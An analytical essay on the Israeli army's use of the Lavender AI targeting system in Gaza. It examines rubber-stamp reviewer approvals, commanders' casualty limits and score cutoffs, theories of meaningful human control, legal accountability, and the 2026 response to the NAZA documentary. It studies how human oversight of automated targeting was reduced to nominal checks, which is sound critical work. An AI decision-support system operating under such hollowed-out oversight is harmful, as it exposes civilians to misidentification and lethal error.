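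The production explanation is too simple on its own, because commanders sometimes accepted fewer strikes for the sake of something else. A limit of five made it "really difficult" for B.'s team to attack, and E. recalled that the army stopped bombing junior militants to save munitions for a possible war in Lebanon. The military intelligence database also shows that the army eventually tried to establish, name by name, which militants it had killed.

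Command policy and a production count can also work together. Let cᵢ be the estimated number of civilian deaths in strike i, and L the limit. Officers under pressure for output would carry out as many strikes as they could, provided that for each one

cᵢ ≤ L

This rule leaves out the value of the target, which the law requires an attacker to weigh against the expected deaths. It fits most of what Abraham's sources said about junior militants. They described a firm limit on expected deaths, constant demand for names, and little interest in whether a particular man was worth attacking. Commanders set the limit and created the demand, so command policy explains the strikes best overall, and a production count determined how many people the policy reached. The legal explanation fits better for the units that insisted on proof of membership and for strikes that pilots called off.

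Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, warns that automation lets political leaders deny intent and blame mass casualties on machine error. The dated orders weaken that defence because they show that people, not software, chose the limits, but they do not show what those people intended. An order allowing 20 deaths could reflect indifference to civilians, a desire for revenge, or a sincere belief that Israel's survival was at stake. D. told +972 Magazine that the policy was so permissive that he thought it had "an element of revenge", but he also said that nobody had given revenge as the goal.

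The army's own records could separate the three explanations, because each predicts a different pattern.

| Record | If strikes tracked command policy | If they tracked a production count | If they tracked the law imperfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes after the limit fell to five | Fewer strikes | Officers add names until the number recovers | Fewer strikes, with the least valuable targets dropped first |
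| Strikes refused although within the limit | Rare | Rare, especially on days short of targets | Regular, and more common for junior targets |
| Dates of changes to the score cutoff | Follow new orders | Follow shortages of targets | Follow discoveries of error |
| Reviewers' rejection rates | Change when the required checks change | Fall when output is behind | Rise when the evidence is weak |
| Estimated deaths on 8 to 10 October, under the cap of 500 a day | Anywhere below 500 | Close to 500 each day | Depend on which targets justified the risk |

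The last row tests a concern that Michael Schmitt raised with the New York Times. Military officials described the daily cap as a precaution, but Schmitt thought mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota they had to reach. Totals just under 500 every day would support his concern, although an army with more targets than it was allowed to strike could produce the same totals without a quota.

The days after the limit fell to five would be a better test, if B. remembers them correctly. Comparing a log of names added to the tracking system with a log of strikes would show whether officers accepted a slower campaign or looked for more men who lived with smaller families.

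## Whether control by commanders makes the approval meaningful

If the officers' accounts are right, B.'s 20-second check changed almost nothing, while the orders from above him changed a great deal. One could conclude that the strikes had escaped human control, because the person who signed for each one hardly thought about it. One could also conclude the opposite, since an army is supposed to do what its commanders decide. The second conclusion rests on three premises:

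1. A system is under meaningful human control if it tracks the reasons of the relevant people.
2. Commanders are relevant people.
3. The strikes tracked commanders' reasons.

The system would then have been under meaningful human control, even if the individual approvals were empty. That would rebut the charge that a machine was choosing whom to kill, but it would not make the strikes lawful or right. It would also help a prosecutor, because people in control are accountable for what they do.

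The first premise sets a lower standard for meaningful control than the theory it comes from. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven presented tracking and tracing as two necessary conditions, so a system that tracks the right reasons is still not under meaningful control if nobody properly understands it. The three premises could therefore show at most that the targeting process met one of these conditions.

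### Orders as an extension of the will

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, sets a lower bar for control. He argues that a weapon that selects its own targets must extend its user's will to count as under the user's control. It does this if the user knows the weapon well enough to foresee what it is likely to do and can set limits that narrow the possible results.

Wood starts with a thermostat. If he sets his office to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, the device turns the heating and cooling on and off without his input, but the temperature is still his doing. He then imagines a smarter device that senses how warm he feels. A colleague visits who has a medical condition and could become ill in a cold room. Wood is wearing a thick sweater, so the device cools the room. It does not respond to the moral reason to keep the room warm. In Wood's view, he still controlled the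 thermostat, and he failed his colleague, perhaps because he forgot.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that autonomous weapons could track the moral reasons that matter. Wood replies that the law does not require any weapon to do so. A grenade cannot tell soldiers from civilians, so a soldier has to consider who may be in a building before throwing one in. With a weapon that selects targets, users do this thinking when they set limits on it. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that may mistake a bulldozer for a tank. Its users can keep it away from building sites, send it into farmland only at night, make it switch off after an hour, or raise the confidence level it must reach before attacking. Using Sean Welsh's terms, Wood says that such rules are set in the "policy loop" and carried out in the "firing loop". He argues that control requires people in the policy loop.

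According to the officers, Israeli commanders were in the policy loop because they decided to bomb junior militants at home and set the casualty limits. Officers also changed Lavender's cutoff, a confidence threshold of the kind Wood describes. If limits set beforehand are enough to control an unsupervised weapon, they would seem to be enough to control a process that still includes a reviewer.

Wood himself rejects that step. He calls decision-support systems a prime example of "will-offloading", in which people hand their judgement to a machine. The software's recommendation comes first and shapes what the person then thinks. People who simply defer to it become "meat-robots pressing buttons", even if every strike formally needs their consent. Wood also rejects the reply that a superior who sets the software's parameters and tells subordinates to act on its output is doing the same as someone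 who deploys an autonomous weapon. He sees a difference in kind, because whoever deploys the weapon must consider the whole engagement in advance, including which bystanders may be present, whereas with decision support the software produces the decisions and people become involved only afterwards.

The idea of offloading one's will to the software describes B. well, but it is less convincing for his commanders. They chose a limit of 20 and approved sweeping use of the list. The software had proposed neither, so they were not deferring to a recommendation. From their position, a reviewer who approves every male name works much like a component of a weapon. The less he checks, the more closely the result depends on their orders, so they could have been exercising their will through B. even if he had offloaded his own.

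Lavender's use differed from the responsible use of a weapon because it was much broader and its results were harder to foresee. In Wood's example, a user sends a weapon to destroy the armoured vehicles in one grid square, and Wood thinks responsible use requires narrow limits of place and time. Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza, and lowering its cutoff widened the range of possible results. Commanders could foresee roughly what share of the names was wrong, but they could not reliably foresee how many people would die in a given house, because the estimates were poor and the army had stopped checking the results of strikes on junior targets. Wood's comparison for such a case is someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. The shooter controls the gun and is using it criminally, even though he does not control where each bullet lands.

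Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, sets stricter conditions for deciding in advance. Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide. A commander would write a similar directive for autonomous systems after consulting experts, practising with the systems in simulation and taking time to reflect. Commanders who received only part of the relevant information could not be fully responsible for the result. Devitt also warns that medical directives often fail to improve outcomes, because conditions near the end of life change fast and rarely match the plan.

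The order allowing 20 civilian deaths came on the day of the attack, which left commanders little time for this kind of preparation. But they revised the policy several times that autumn, so the later limits were not just a first reaction to the attack.

### If good faith is missing

Wood assumes throughout that the people using these systems act in good faith, meaning they are at least trying to obey the law. He thinks that without this assumption, no rule would matter and studying control would be pointless.

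Without the assumption, a system can still be controlled, but control no longer implies that it is likely to be used acceptably. A thermostat, for example, works equally well for an owner who wants his guests to be cold. In Wood's examples, users who learn of a weakness take precautions, but the officers described an army that reduced its checks after learning that about one name in ten was wrong. The same settings can narrow or widen the results, depending on how careful the user is.

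Some conduct also falls between good faith and bad. Commanders who believed the army's lawyers had settled the matter may have been sincere, yet never asked whether a particular strike was justified. Rules can constrain even people who dislike them, as the limit of five constrained B. So Wood is too quick to conclude that rules matter only to people of good faith. But outsiders who cannot assume good faith need to know how an army used its controls, as well as what controls it had.

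### Who did the checking

The way air forces work strongly supports the second premise. Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons*, drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners to describe a routine F-16 mission against a military compound. Before take-off, the pilot receives a file with the target's description and coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, the recommended bombs and a forecast of cloud and heavy rain. The pilot flies to the release area without seeing the compound and presses a switch when the aircraft's computer suggests it. The bomb then steers itself by satellite. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law.

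If such a pilot's limited role proves a lack of control, air forces lacked control long before they used AI to find targets. Ekelhof concluded that one should ask whether the organisation ensures control over the critical decisions. Asking whether the pilot has control may be a mistake, she argued, because many people share it, including those who set objectives, approve targets, estimate civilian harm and choose weapons. She developed the argument in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In an article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Heather Roff, who helped to develop the idea of meaningful human control, similarly describes control as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

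Like the F-16 pilot, B. added little of his own. But the pilot can reasonably rely on other people because they have done their share of the work.

| Question | Ekelhof's F-16 mission | Strikes on junior militants, by the officers' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a lawful target? | Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander vetted it | Lavender's score, then in some units only a check of the target's sex |
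| How many civilians are at risk? | Staff estimated the harm and planned how to reduce it | Software scaled down the pre-war population |
| Which weapon is suitable? | Planners recommended one for this target | Unguided bombs, as a rule |
| Is the target still there? | A compound does not move | Sometimes the last alert was hours old |

In units like B.'s, it seems that nobody examined whether the particular man was a fighter. Sharing out the work can hide such a gap, because everyone has some reason to think that another person has filled it. The reviewer could trust the sample that intelligence staff had checked, the planner could trust the reviewer, and the pilot could trust them both. A commander could trust a written procedure that required independent examination. No source shows that all of them reasoned this way, but the risk is easy to calculate. If three people independently checked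 a list with 3,700 wrong names and each caught half the errors that reached them, about 460 would remain:

3,700 × 0.5³ ≈ 463

If each of the three assumed that the other two had checked, all 3,700 would remain.

Common practice is also an unreliable guide to how much control is enough. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) examines air defence systems, whose operators may have only a couple of seconds to authorise an attack. It links the difficulties of working with these systems to the shooting down of civilian airliners, including in 1988, 2014 and 2020. Decades of use have nonetheless led militaries to treat a reduced form of control as appropriate, though nobody deliberately chose that standard. Ekelhof's case shows that control can be shared, but an army still has to show that the combined control is sufficient.

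The second premise is true, then, but it isn't enough to support the argument's conclusion, because commanders are only some of the people whose reasons matter. Their reasons normally outrank a reviewer's, but the law outranks theirs, so a process that followed commanders in breaking the law would fail to track the more important reasons.

### What an order could not see

Bombing changed when commanders changed their orders, which is good evidence for the third premise. But it is stronger evidence that the strikes tracked commanders' instructions than that they tracked the reasons behind them. When an aircraft bombed a house that the target had left, the crew followed the commander's orders but did not achieve his purpose of killing a militant. If he had known in time that the target had left, he would presumably have cancelled the strike.

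A defender of the argument could answer that commanders were pursuing their purpose across the whole list and had accepted that some strikes would fail, as one of Abraham's sources accepted Lavender's errors. If so, the process did what commanders wanted, but their purpose left out facts about individual people that could decide whether killing them was justified.

A commander issuing an order that covers thousands of people cannot list every relevant fact, such as that one man left Hamas six months ago or that relatives moved into a house that afternoon, but can instruct someone to look for such facts and stop the strike if they find any. Commanders can therefore decide in advance and still have individual cases considered, provided that someone has the time to check for exceptions and the authority to act on them. HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, warns that decision-support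 tools may reduce the weighing of civilian harm to a numerical calculation and displace the contextual judgement that the law relies on.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do. If the same objection applies to approvals that people give automatically, a process with very few errors could still be unacceptable. That case would be harder to make against both Lavender's critics and its defenders, since they mostly argue about how many mistakes the system made.

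A deeper fault in the argument is that "reasons" can change meaning between the first premise and the third. The evidence about orders and limits concerns what moved commanders, their motivating reasons, but Veluwenkamp holds that control requires a system to track normative reasons. If he is right, showing that the army obeyed its commanders does not establish the third premise in the sense the argument needs. The limits reflected normative reasons only in part, since they did not account for how important a junior militant was and relied on poor counts of the people inside.

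One could avoid the problem by using motivating reasons in both premises. Wood's thermostat example suggests this approach, because a thermostat serves its owner's wishes whether or not they are good. The tracking argument then works for most of the strikes on junior militants after the first week. However, it shows only that the process did what the people in charge wanted, and an openly criminal attack that went to plan would pass the same test.

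### Absent control and misused control

Calling the approvals meaningless can imply either that nobody had control or that people had control and misused it. Both views appear in the debate about Gaza, sometimes in the same article. In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* argued that the killing resulted from concerted human decisions. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told the magazine that part of the problem was how the army used its systems, and that "those are human decisions". The technology reporter Brian Merchant said that AI gives militaries a rationale for violence they may already have wanted. But Alonso Gurmendi Dunkelberg, a lecturer in international relations, was struck by how much autonomy the army had given the technology.

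Lawyers are similarly divided. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, discuss Gaza under the heading of an illusion of human control. They want courts to adapt the rules on command responsibility and accessory liability by recognising "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators". A 2024 Verfassungsblog article on Lavender argues that the system creates no gap in responsibility. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* describes a broader failure in Gaza to respect fundamental legal obligations, which suggests that better software would not have been enough.

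The choice between these verdicts affects whom to blame and what to change.

| | If control was absent | If control was present and wrongly used |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Bear little blame for results they could not affect | May bear blame for knowingly carrying out unlawful orders |
| Commanders | Are to blame for using a process they could not steer | Are to blame for the limits, cutoffs and checks they chose |
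| Main remedy | Suspend or redesign the process | Change the orders and investigate those who gave them |
| A remedy that would miss the problem | Replacing one commander | Giving reviewers more time under the same orders |

Both verdicts can be true, but of different people. Judging by his account, B. had almost no control over which men the army attacked. The phrase "nominal human input", which GRIP's *Algorithmic targeting* (2025) takes from a communication by the State of Palestine to the UN, fits his role well. His superiors, however, could have demanded proof of membership, as some units did, or slowed the supply of names. GRIP also connects the software to Momentum, a military programme begun in 2020 to destroy an enemy's capabilities in the shortest possible time. The army had therefore made speed a goal well before October 2023.

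For strikes on junior militants, the evidence suggests that commanders had control and, if the officers are right about the checks, used it wrongly. The main qualification is that commanders lacked control over effects they knew too little about, such as the real number of deaths in the houses they bombed, but much of that ignorance followed from their decision to stop checking. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) holds that the most pressing ethical risk of military AI is that commanders will use it as an excuse to give up their responsibility for judgement. A commander who does this is still to blame, because he chose to give up the judgement.

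### What would make a signature count

Giving B. an hour for each name would have changed little if he still had to check only whether the target was a man. Improving the approval process would require changing what reviewers look for and what they are allowed to do when they find it.

Before UN talks in June 2026, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states excluded unreliable data and data gathered in violation of human rights, and until the systems were predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. States would also have to keep the speed and scale of military systems within the cognitive capacities of their users, and ensure that life-and-death decisions were informed, deliberate and never automated in practice.

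These are reasonable aims, but the briefing does not specify how long a check should take or what error rate is tolerable. An army could claim to meet most of them already, and in its published procedure the IDF promises something close to an informed and deliberate decision. If armies turned the requirements into rules that an inspector could test, it would be harder to claim compliance without complying.

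A rule on cognitive capacity could start from how long a proper check takes. If it takes an hour, a reviewer working a ten-hour shift should receive at most ten names, and any others the software has found would have to wait. To show that approval was not automatic, the army could require reviewers to write down what evidence, apart from the score, supports each target. An inspector could then see whether reviewers refused more often when the evidence was weak. Traceability would mean keeping the score, the cutoff in force that day and the reviewer's reasons in one file.

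Bode first recommends stating what each person in the process is there to achieve. Possible goals include preserving accountability, correcting the system's mistakes, stopping it in an emergency, slowing decisions down and protecting human dignity. B.'s approval may have helped preserve accountability by putting an officer's name to the decision, but it did very little to correct mistakes. Under Bode's approach, a brief check could be acceptable for someone whose only job is to stop the system in an emergency, as long as someone else has the job of finding errors and enough time to do it.

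Commanders' approvals need similar rules. Before renewing a casualty limit, a general should see how many people recent strikes killed, how many deaths the software had predicted, and how many of the targets turned out to be civilians. Without these figures, the general has as little information about the policy as B. had about a name. Devitt's condition that commanders have all the relevant facts supports this requirement.

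### The cost of a slower check

Slower approval can lead to deaths as well as prevent them. Filler describes a growing fear among American planners that hesitation could put them at a strategic disadvantage against an adversary such as China, whose forces use AI to make decisions faster than people can react. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* argues that Western limits based on meaningful human control make strategic sense only alongside verifiable international commitments. Without such commitments, it argues, countries that adopt the limits accept the disadvantages without producing the humanitarian benefits that would justify them. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes commanders who must answer for AI recommendations that they cannot fully audit and have at most ninety seconds to consider.

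Human Rights Watch argues that, legally, the precautions an army can feasibly take depend on the circumstances, but an army that chooses a method that leaves too little time for them cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. This argument rules out the excuse, but longer checks still carry a risk, because a militant who escapes during one may go on to kill someone.

How the costs compare depends on the kind of target. Take an invented list of 100 men at home, ten of whom are not militants. A longer check finds five of the ten, but during the delay nine of the 90 militants get away. The army therefore carries out 14 fewer strikes. If each strike would have killed four bystanders, the check spares 56 bystanders and five wrongly listed men:

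14 × 4 + 5 = 61

The nine militants who escaped would have to kill more than 61 people, or about seven each, before the delay caused more deaths than it prevented. If the 100 men were instead on a list of suspected rocket crews in open country, with no bystanders nearby, the same check would spare only the five wrongly listed men. The delay would then cause more deaths than it prevented if the nine who escaped killed six people between them. The calculation leaves out the militants' own lives and counts all others equally, which not everyone would accept, but the contrast between the two lists does not depend on the exact figures.

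The fear of losing a race against an equally advanced enemy also barely applies to junior militants in Gaza, since Hamas had no comparable air force or targeting system. An army could check targets quickly when crews are about to fire and take longer when the targets are men at home. Israel's army already made a similar distinction in November 2023. Kingsley reported that it halved the casualty limit for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

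## Who understood the system and can answer for it

The tracing condition requires that at least one person was in a position to understand both the system and their own responsibility for its effects. The strikes on junior militants appear to have followed commanders' orders, but commanders can direct a process without understanding it, so this does not show that any of them knew enough to answer for the results.

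### What each role knew and could change

The people with technical knowledge of the system and the people with authority were mostly at opposite ends of the targeting process. The entries below rely mainly on accounts from anonymous officers, and the entry on legal advisers relies on one officer's account.

| Role | What they reportedly knew | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Whom the software learned from, and which traits raised a score | The training data and the model |
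| Officers who set the score cutoff | That a lower cutoff produced more names | How many people became nominations |
| Reviewers | That about one name in ten was wrong | In some units, little more than whether a woman stayed on the list |
| Legal advisers | That the policy allowed 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant | Whether the policy had legal approval |
| Strike commanders | The target, the casualty estimate and the limit | Whether and when to strike, and with what weapon |
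| Senior command | The result of the sample check | The limits, the required checks and the use of the list |
| Political leaders | The expected toll of some of the largest strikes | The war's aims, and whether some of those strikes went ahead |
| Technology suppliers | What they sold, but little about its use | Whether to keep selling it |

Yossi Sariel came closest to having both an understanding of the system and authority over it. His book shows that he understood how traits raise a person's rating, and Scharf and Bazzy write that Unit 8200, which he commanded, developed Lavender. He could presumably have ordered better training examples or a second sample check. But no source says that he set the casualty limits or approved strikes.

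The man who had worked with Lavender's data science team knew that the team had trained the software partly on employees of the Internal Security Ministry. Nobody has reported whether the officers who moved the cutoff knew this. Senior commanders probably knew the result of the sample check, since the army approved sweeping use of the list after the check. They may have known little else about the software, because the reports they received reportedly did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm.

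If the army's international law department approved the limit of 20, as A. said, its lawyers knew the number. They also needed to know how crudely the army counted the people in each house, because a limit does not protect people if the count is far too low. They might have learned this from a formal legal review of the software. Scharf and Bazzy note that Additional Protocol I, which Israel never joined, requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare in this way.

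Suppliers were further from the strikes. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, write that Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? are not foundation models, the general-purpose systems that companies such as OpenAI sell. They worry that militaries are now adapting such models, which companies have trained partly on civilians' personal data. Avi Hasson, who heads an organisation that promotes Israeli start-ups, said that reservists from Google, Meta and Microsoft had brought the Israeli army know-how and access to key technologies. A reservist like this may understand a targeting system well even if his employer knows nothing about it.

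### Whether the split breaks tracing

Radeljić argues that AI divides responsibility among algorithm designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders, and that this division becomes a way to evade responsibility because none of them fully owns the act. Scharf and Bazzy likewise warn of an "accountability chasm". They cite the philosophical problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that nobody seems to have contributed enough to deserve blame.

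However, each person's blame does not have to shrink as more people share it. If two officers both know that a house is full of civilians and both approve an unlawful strike on it, each can be fully to blame. Involving many people makes tracing fail only if it also splits the necessary understanding among them so that nobody has enough of it.

A commander can know enough to answer for the system without reading its code. Suppose the army attacks 1,000 people from a list on which one name in ten is wrong. If the errors are unrelated, the number of people attacked by mistake will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. The commander cannot say who they will be but knows roughly how many to expect. A hospital director who learned that one bottle in ten was mislabelled, and then told nurses to stop checking the labels, would still be to blame for the deaths even if nobody knew which patients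 would die.

On this view, there is no gap in responsibility, at least for the policy as a whole, because commanders knew the error rate and the casualty limits. It is less clear that this knowledge covers every kind of mistake. A general who hears that the system is 90 percent accurate may assume the errors are random. The man who worked with the data scientists had reason to expect many of them to fall on police and rescue workers, because the training examples included their colleagues. He could not change the policy himself, so if he did not tell the general, the person who could change it did not know where the errors would fall.

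Even then, a general who did not know who the wrong ones were could still have been "in a position to understand." Intelligence staff had just checked several hundred names by hand, and he could have asked them. Unless someone hid the answer from him, his ignorance does not break tracing. The army also no longer counted the dead in each house after strikes on junior targets, so commanders' ignorance of those numbers traces back to an earlier choice, as the drunk driver's condition at the time of a crash does. Similarly, commanders have a legal duty to seek out reasonably available information and may not rely unreasonably on subordinates' assurances.

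Scharf and Bazzy describe an Israeli strike in late 2023 that killed Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, and more than 125 civilians. Israel had spent months looking for Biari and used an experimental AI tool to estimate his location from intercepted calls. Before the strike, people in the military warned that killing him would mean destroying several apartment buildings. How the tool worked hardly matters to the question of blame, because no one needed to understand it to take that warning into account. Scharf and Bazzy nonetheless see the strike as a case in which AI complicates accountability.

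Some deaths would still be nobody's fault. If a militant gives his phone to a stranger an hour before a strike, and a careful check fails to detect it, the stranger's death may be the kind of accident that happens in every war. In Gaza, the obstacle to assigning blame is mostly a lack of evidence. The public does not know who approved the sweeping use of Lavender's list, what that person had read, or who moved the cutoff on a given day. Scharf and Bazzy note that if a system has changed since an attack, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how it worked at the time. Keeping a dated copy of each version would avoid this.

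### Reviewers as scapegoats

The person who signed an approval is often the easiest to find. B. approved names that he had no real chance to examine, under a protocol that other people wrote. If an inquiry looked no further than him, he would take the blame for choices made above him, and commanders would have a reason to keep requiring such signatures. Scharf and Bazzy agree that holding analysts solely responsible would not address failures in the protocol.

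This doesn't make reviewers blameless. Responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control the system, which varied even among officers doing similar work. The officer who added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative had a real choice, which he himself described as serious. B. had much less choice about each name, but he knew that roughly one in ten was wrong and continued. According to Ben Kimon's *‘Blood libel’* (2026), some soldiers in *NAZA* say they were involved in "war crimes and genocide", so they at least do not place all the responsibility on their superiors.

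### Software as a subordinate

Criminal law already has a way to reach commanders who did not give an unlawful order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, as the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) sets it out, a military commander is liable if:

- the commander had effective control over the forces that committed a crime;
- the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so;
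- the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it, or to refer it for investigation.

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to apply this doctrine to AI by treating decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duties to train, restrain and discipline soldiers would then have counterparts for software. Training would mean designing the system to comply with distinction and proportionality, testing it in controlled conditions and correcting its errors. Restraint would mean monitoring it in use and being able to override or halt it. Discipline would fall on the people responsible for it, because software cannot be at fault. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, since each has some authority over how the system behaves.

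The proposal is attractive because its standard of knowledge is "should have known." Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, which are hard to prove against someone who relied on a recommendation. "Should have known" is easier to prove, and it removes the incentive to avoid asking how a system works. A commander who approved a list without finding out its error rate would be in a worse legal position than one who had checked.

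The main objection to treating software as a subordinate is that a superior is liable for somebody else's crime, and software cannot commit one. It has no intent, as Scharf and Bazzy accept. They also cite the lawyer Guido Acquaviva, who noted in 2023 that the doctrine's focus on human beings may leave a gap for autonomous weapons. They argue that courts should adapt the doctrine by analogy. But the ICC's statute requires judges to read the definition of a crime strictly and not to extend it by analogy. A defence lawyer would surely argue that the same caution rules out a new kind of subordinate.

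The analogy may not be needed in Gaza, because every strike involved human subordinates. If a reviewer or a targeting officer committed a war crime, the existing doctrine already covers a superior who should have known. If each of them made an honest mistake, treating the software as a subordinate would create a crime that no person had committed. Senior commanders are also reported to have set the limits and authorised the use of the list, which goes beyond poor supervision. If those orders were criminal, prosecutors could charge the commanders with giving them, without having to show that they failed to control anyone.

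The doctrine is also hard to extend to engineers, because a developer who has handed over a program usually cannot stop an officer from using it and so lacks effective control. The ICC's statute also sets a different test for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. Showing that a company's engineer or a minister "should have known" would therefore not be enough to convict them.

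Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal, accessory liability, suits suppliers better. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons to the attackers, knowing what they were likely to do, but had not carried out the killings himself. By the same logic, people who build or provide a targeting system could be accessories to the crimes it makes possible, with the software treated as a "digital co-perpetrator".

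The comparison is weaker on knowledge. The court convicted Katanga under a rule that requires an accessory either to aim to further a group's criminal activity or to know that the group intends to commit the crime. A data scientist who knows that one name in ten is wrong knows of a risk, but does not necessarily know that commanders intend to attack civilians. Scharf and Bazzy would extend liability to people who "should have known" that they were enabling a system that bypassed legal safeguards. They reject strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, but their standard moves some way towards it.

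### What has followed from the strikes

The best-known departures from the Israeli army's leadership were over its failure to prevent the attack of 7 October. Aharon Haliva resigned as head of military intelligence in April 2024, Sariel announced his resignation that September, and Herzi Halevi announced his in January 2025, each citing that failure. The army has punished officers over individual strikes, including two it dismissed in April 2024 after a drone attack killed foreign aid workers, but it has published no inquiry into Lavender or the casualty limits.

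Such an inquiry would face a conflict of interest. The Military Advocate General decides whether to open criminal investigations and also heads the corps whose lawyers advise on targeting. If A.'s account of the limit of 20 is right, investigators would have to examine advice from their own organisation.

International courts have come closer to holding political leaders to account than to examining the software. On 21 November 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, who had been defence minister until earlier that month. The court said there were reasonable grounds to believe that both men were responsible, as civilian superiors, for intentionally directing attacks against civilians. But the judges could make findings on only two such incidents, and the announcement doesn't mention Lavender or the Gospel. Much of the rest of the case concerns the denial of food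 and other aid. Israel rejects the court's jurisdiction.

South Africa's genocide case against Israel, filed at the International Court of Justice in December 2023, concerns state responsibility, so the court cannot convict an officer or a minister. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza and repeated the finding in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Netanyahu demands criminal probe into Israeli soldiers featured in Gaza documentary* (2026). Israel rejects this finding too, and the commission cannot try anyone.

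Microsoft, a supplier, took one of the few concrete steps. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and that officers had used them to prepare air strikes. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry. He said the company's review had found evidence supporting parts of the report.

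Smith's stated reason was that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, so the decision was not a judgement on any strike. The company had examined its own business records and not the ministry's data, so it could see that the unit was using its services but had limited means of knowing what for. Its power was also limited, since the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere, according to the Guardian.

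### The pursuit of the film's witnesses

Israeli leaders reacted faster to *NAZA* than they had to the practices it describes. On 14 September 2026, four days after the premiere, the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, ordered a review of possible legal action and an investigation into leaks of classified material. Ben Kimon reports that the Military Advocate General and the commanders of Unit 8200 and the air force attended the meeting where he gave these orders. Zamir also set up a team to counter the film's claims. He did not order an examination of the strikes in any of these steps.

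Reports differ on how the army responded. *IDF seeks Shin Bet help probing NAZA film, possible classified leaks* (Yehoshua, 2026) reported on 15 September that the army was already examining the testimony and wanted help from the Shin Bet. Columbia Journalism Review cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that the army had not begun an investigation or decided whether to, because its officials had not seen the film. The two reports may refer to different things, such as an internal security check and a criminal investigation.

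On 11 October Netanyahu wrote to the attorney general, the head of the Shin Bet and Zamir. Xinhua, which saw a copy of the letter, reports that he demanded they identify everyone involved in the film and bring prosecutions for security breaches, criminal defamation and harm to state interests. Euronews' *Benjamin Netanyahu orders prosecution of 'NAZA' documentary interviewees* (2026) uses the word "orders" in its headline, but its summary describes a call for a criminal investigation. None of these reports mentions an arrest or a charge.

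The government has a legitimate interest in protecting intelligence methods, and an officer who reveals them may break the law even if what he says about civilian deaths is true. According to Ben Kimon, military officials said that the film was significantly damaging the army's activities abroad, and that they were particularly concerned about Unit 8200, which works with foreign counterparts. A film can contain both secrets and falsehoods, but proving the accusation of leaking could weaken the accusation of lying. If prosecutors proved that an interviewee had disclosed genuine secrets about targeting, they would also show that he had access to them, and the military has questioned whether some of these people knew enough to judge what they describe.

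The state has also treated soldiers who speak about targeting very differently depending on what they say. The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu demands investigation into 'NAZA' documentary participants* reports that three days before Netanyahu's letter, the head of the National Public Diplomacy Directorate gave certificates of appreciation to the makers of a rebuttal film featuring soldiers' testimony. The soldiers in that film may have had permission to speak. Netanyahu and the culture minister have both called for the makers of *NAZA* to lose their citizenship, according to Akram-Boshar (2026) in *Netanyahu orders investigation and prosecution of Israeli soldiers in NAZA*.

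Some of the film's interviewees may share responsibility for unlawful strikes, and may be able to say who gave the orders and what those people knew. An investigator trying to trace responsibility upwards could offer junior officers protection in return for talking, then check their testimony against the army's approval logs. Netanyahu's letter instead gives others who know how the system worked a strong reason to keep quiet.
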